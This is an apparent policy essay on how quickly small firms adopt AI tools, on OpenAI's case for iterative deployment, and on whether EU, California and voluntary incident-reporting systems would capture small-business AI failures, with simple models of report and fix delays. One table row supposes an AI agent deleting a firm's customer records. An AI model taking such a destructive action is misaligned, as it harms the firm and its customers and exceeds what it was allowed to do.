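Full adoption is worth 1 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.1 in the first period. Society then knows whether the technology is harmful. If society can stop using the technology, it continues only in the 70 percent of cases where the technology is safe, which adds 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If it can't stop, the second period adds only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With these numbers, fast adoption is best when society can reverse it, and adoption near 60 percent is best when it can't.

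The case for speed depends on full adoption being certain to reveal any harm. If it revealed harm only one time in twenty, as in the letting agency example, the value of full adoption with the option to stop would fall from 0.73 to about 0.22. Society would usually keep using a harmful technology because it had heard of no harm. In Gans's model, the absence of reported harm lowers the estimated risk, which is reasonable only if failures produce reports.

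Ordinary use by small firms is closer to Gans's assumptions than to those of Acemoglu and Lensman, because nobody can test the tools on every trade's paperwork in a laboratory, and an owner can cancel a $30 subscription. But cancelling doesn't undo harm already done. If a tenant gave up a flat because the letting agency's chatbot gave a wrong answer, switching off the chatbot won't necessarily get the flat back. The same goes for leaked medical records or money sent to a fraudster. Acemoglu and Lensman add that firms bear only part of the damage they cause (the agency loses a little goodwill when the tenant loses a home), so they may adopt faster than is good for everyone.

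### OpenAI's case for releasing in steps

Iterative deployment means releasing a series of AI systems and using people's experience with each to make the next one safer. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends it as a principle. The principle concerns how fast developers release models rather than how fast firms adopt them, but the two speeds affect each other.

OpenAI's argument assumes that progress is continuous. It used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly any intellectual work, to arrive suddenly. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, problems should be mild before they become serious. But if a new model can suddenly do something dangerous that the last one couldn't, experience with the last one gives little warning.

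The argument also depends on lessons from one model applying to the next. OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Lessons about people may last longer than lessons about models. If owners rarely check the figures in a well-written letter, that will probably still be true next year, when the model makes different mistakes.

There is also good evidence for the premise that real use reveals things that tests miss. *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations because its developers evidently hadn't expected people to talk to it for so long. Unlike a wrong notice period, that failure was easy to notice and fun to share.

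A model also has to stay in use long enough for reports of its failures to reach the developer. Suppose firms use AI 2,000 times a week for a specialised task and the developer replaces the model every six months. Each model then gets about 52,000 uses. The failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses will almost certainly happen, but if firms report only one failure in twenty, the chance that the developer hears of it before replacing the model is only about 23 percent. The next model may have the same fault, a different one or none. Slow adoption combined with frequent releases therefore makes it hard to learn how models fail in small trades, even though slow adoption sounds cautious and frequent releases sound responsive.

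In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), the researcher Ajeya Cotra describes a related limit on developers: they have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Small firms rarely make that choice knowingly. An owner who buys booking software may not know that it has started using a new model.

Finally, the harm along the way has to be bearable. OpenAI accepts that it won't always be, and says it may test some future systems in secure settings, restrict them to trusted users or release only tools that the AI has developed. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argued that the company's post tilts it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. That objection is hard to dismiss when the evidence depends on reports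 that few users make, because a developer that waits for proof will wait longest when the people harmed don't complain.

### Would a small firm's bad experience enter any record?

By late 2026 the law required some companies to report serious AI failures, but it covered few of the AI failures that happen in small businesses.

The EU's AI Act has the broadest duty, requiring suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. A business using such a system must also report any serious incident it identifies to the supplier and the authorities. However, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December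 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until those dates, the reporting rule covers few systems in practice.

Since August 2025, the Act has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office. This covers models that small firms use every day, but a developer can only report an incident it has heard about.

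California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Members of the public can report incidents too. But the law is aimed at catastrophes and covers events such as injury after the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. It defines catastrophic risk as starting at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

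Voluntary databases are another source of safety feedback. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the AI Incident Database valuable but point out that its entries come from news reports, so it contains what journalists found interesting. A chatbot that miscalculates a plumber's sales tax is much less likely to be included than one that insults a celebrity.

| Small firm's experience | EU AI Act | SB 53 | AI Incident Database |
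|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot miscalculates sales tax and the firm pays a $4,000 penalty | No | No | Only if it makes the news |
| Chatbot gives a tenant the wrong notice period | Very unlikely | No | Only if it makes the news |
| Hiring tool unlawfully rejects older applicants | Probably, from December 2027 | No | Only if it makes the news |
| AI agent deletes the firm's customer records | Only if the harm counts as serious | No | Only if it makes the news |

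The EU column applies to firms in the EU. An American firm would mostly have to rely on its supplier's support desk, its insurer or a court. They can get the firm compensation, but they don't necessarily tell the developer or other firms what went wrong.

Requiring every owner to file a government form about a bad email would be unreasonable. Software suppliers could instead pass on the failures their customers report, with the names removed, and developers could publish the totals by trade and type of failure. The supplier already receives the complaint, so the owner wouldn't have to do anything extra.

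### The figures that are missing

To judge whether feedback is keeping pace with use, start with the number of failures that happen before a fix:

failures before the fix = failure rate × uses per week × (weeks until a report + weeks until the fix)

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 uses and one in twenty occurrences is reported, the first report comes after 200,000 uses on average. At least one report is nearly certain after 600,000 uses. In this example, the fix takes 26 weeks from the first report. The table assumes that use stays constant.

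| Uses a week | Failures before the fix | If one in four is reported | If the fix takes 13 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 25 | 9 | 23 |
| 20,000 | 72 | 56 | 46 |
| 2 million | 5,220 | 5,204 | 2,620 |

For a common task, nearly all the harm comes after the first report, so a faster fix helps most. Better reporting helps far more for a specialised task, because most of the harm comes before the first report. Small firms do both kinds of task, so one average for the whole feedback loop would hide the difference.

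Developers and software suppliers have several of the necessary figures: how often firms use AI for each kind of task, how long fixes take after a first report, and what share of users still have the old version. They could publish these in broad categories without naming customers. Growth in use also matters, and adoption is a poor guide to it. At a slope of 0.5, adoption takes about 2.2 years to double from 25 percent, while text output at ChatGPT Enterprise's existing customers was doubling every four and a half months. The 36-week loop in the middle row is much shorter than the doubling time for adoption but nearly twice as long as the one for text output.

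The share of failures that firms notice and report is harder to find, because unreported failures leave no complaints to count. The Census Bureau could survey AI-using firms, asking whether an AI error had cost them or a customer money in the past six months, whether they could put it right, and whom they told. The survey would miss errors that owners never noticed. To estimate those, researchers could take a random sample of AI-written invoices, contracts and customer replies from firms that agree to take part, have accountants and lawyers check them, and compare the errors these reviewers find with the ones the owners reported.
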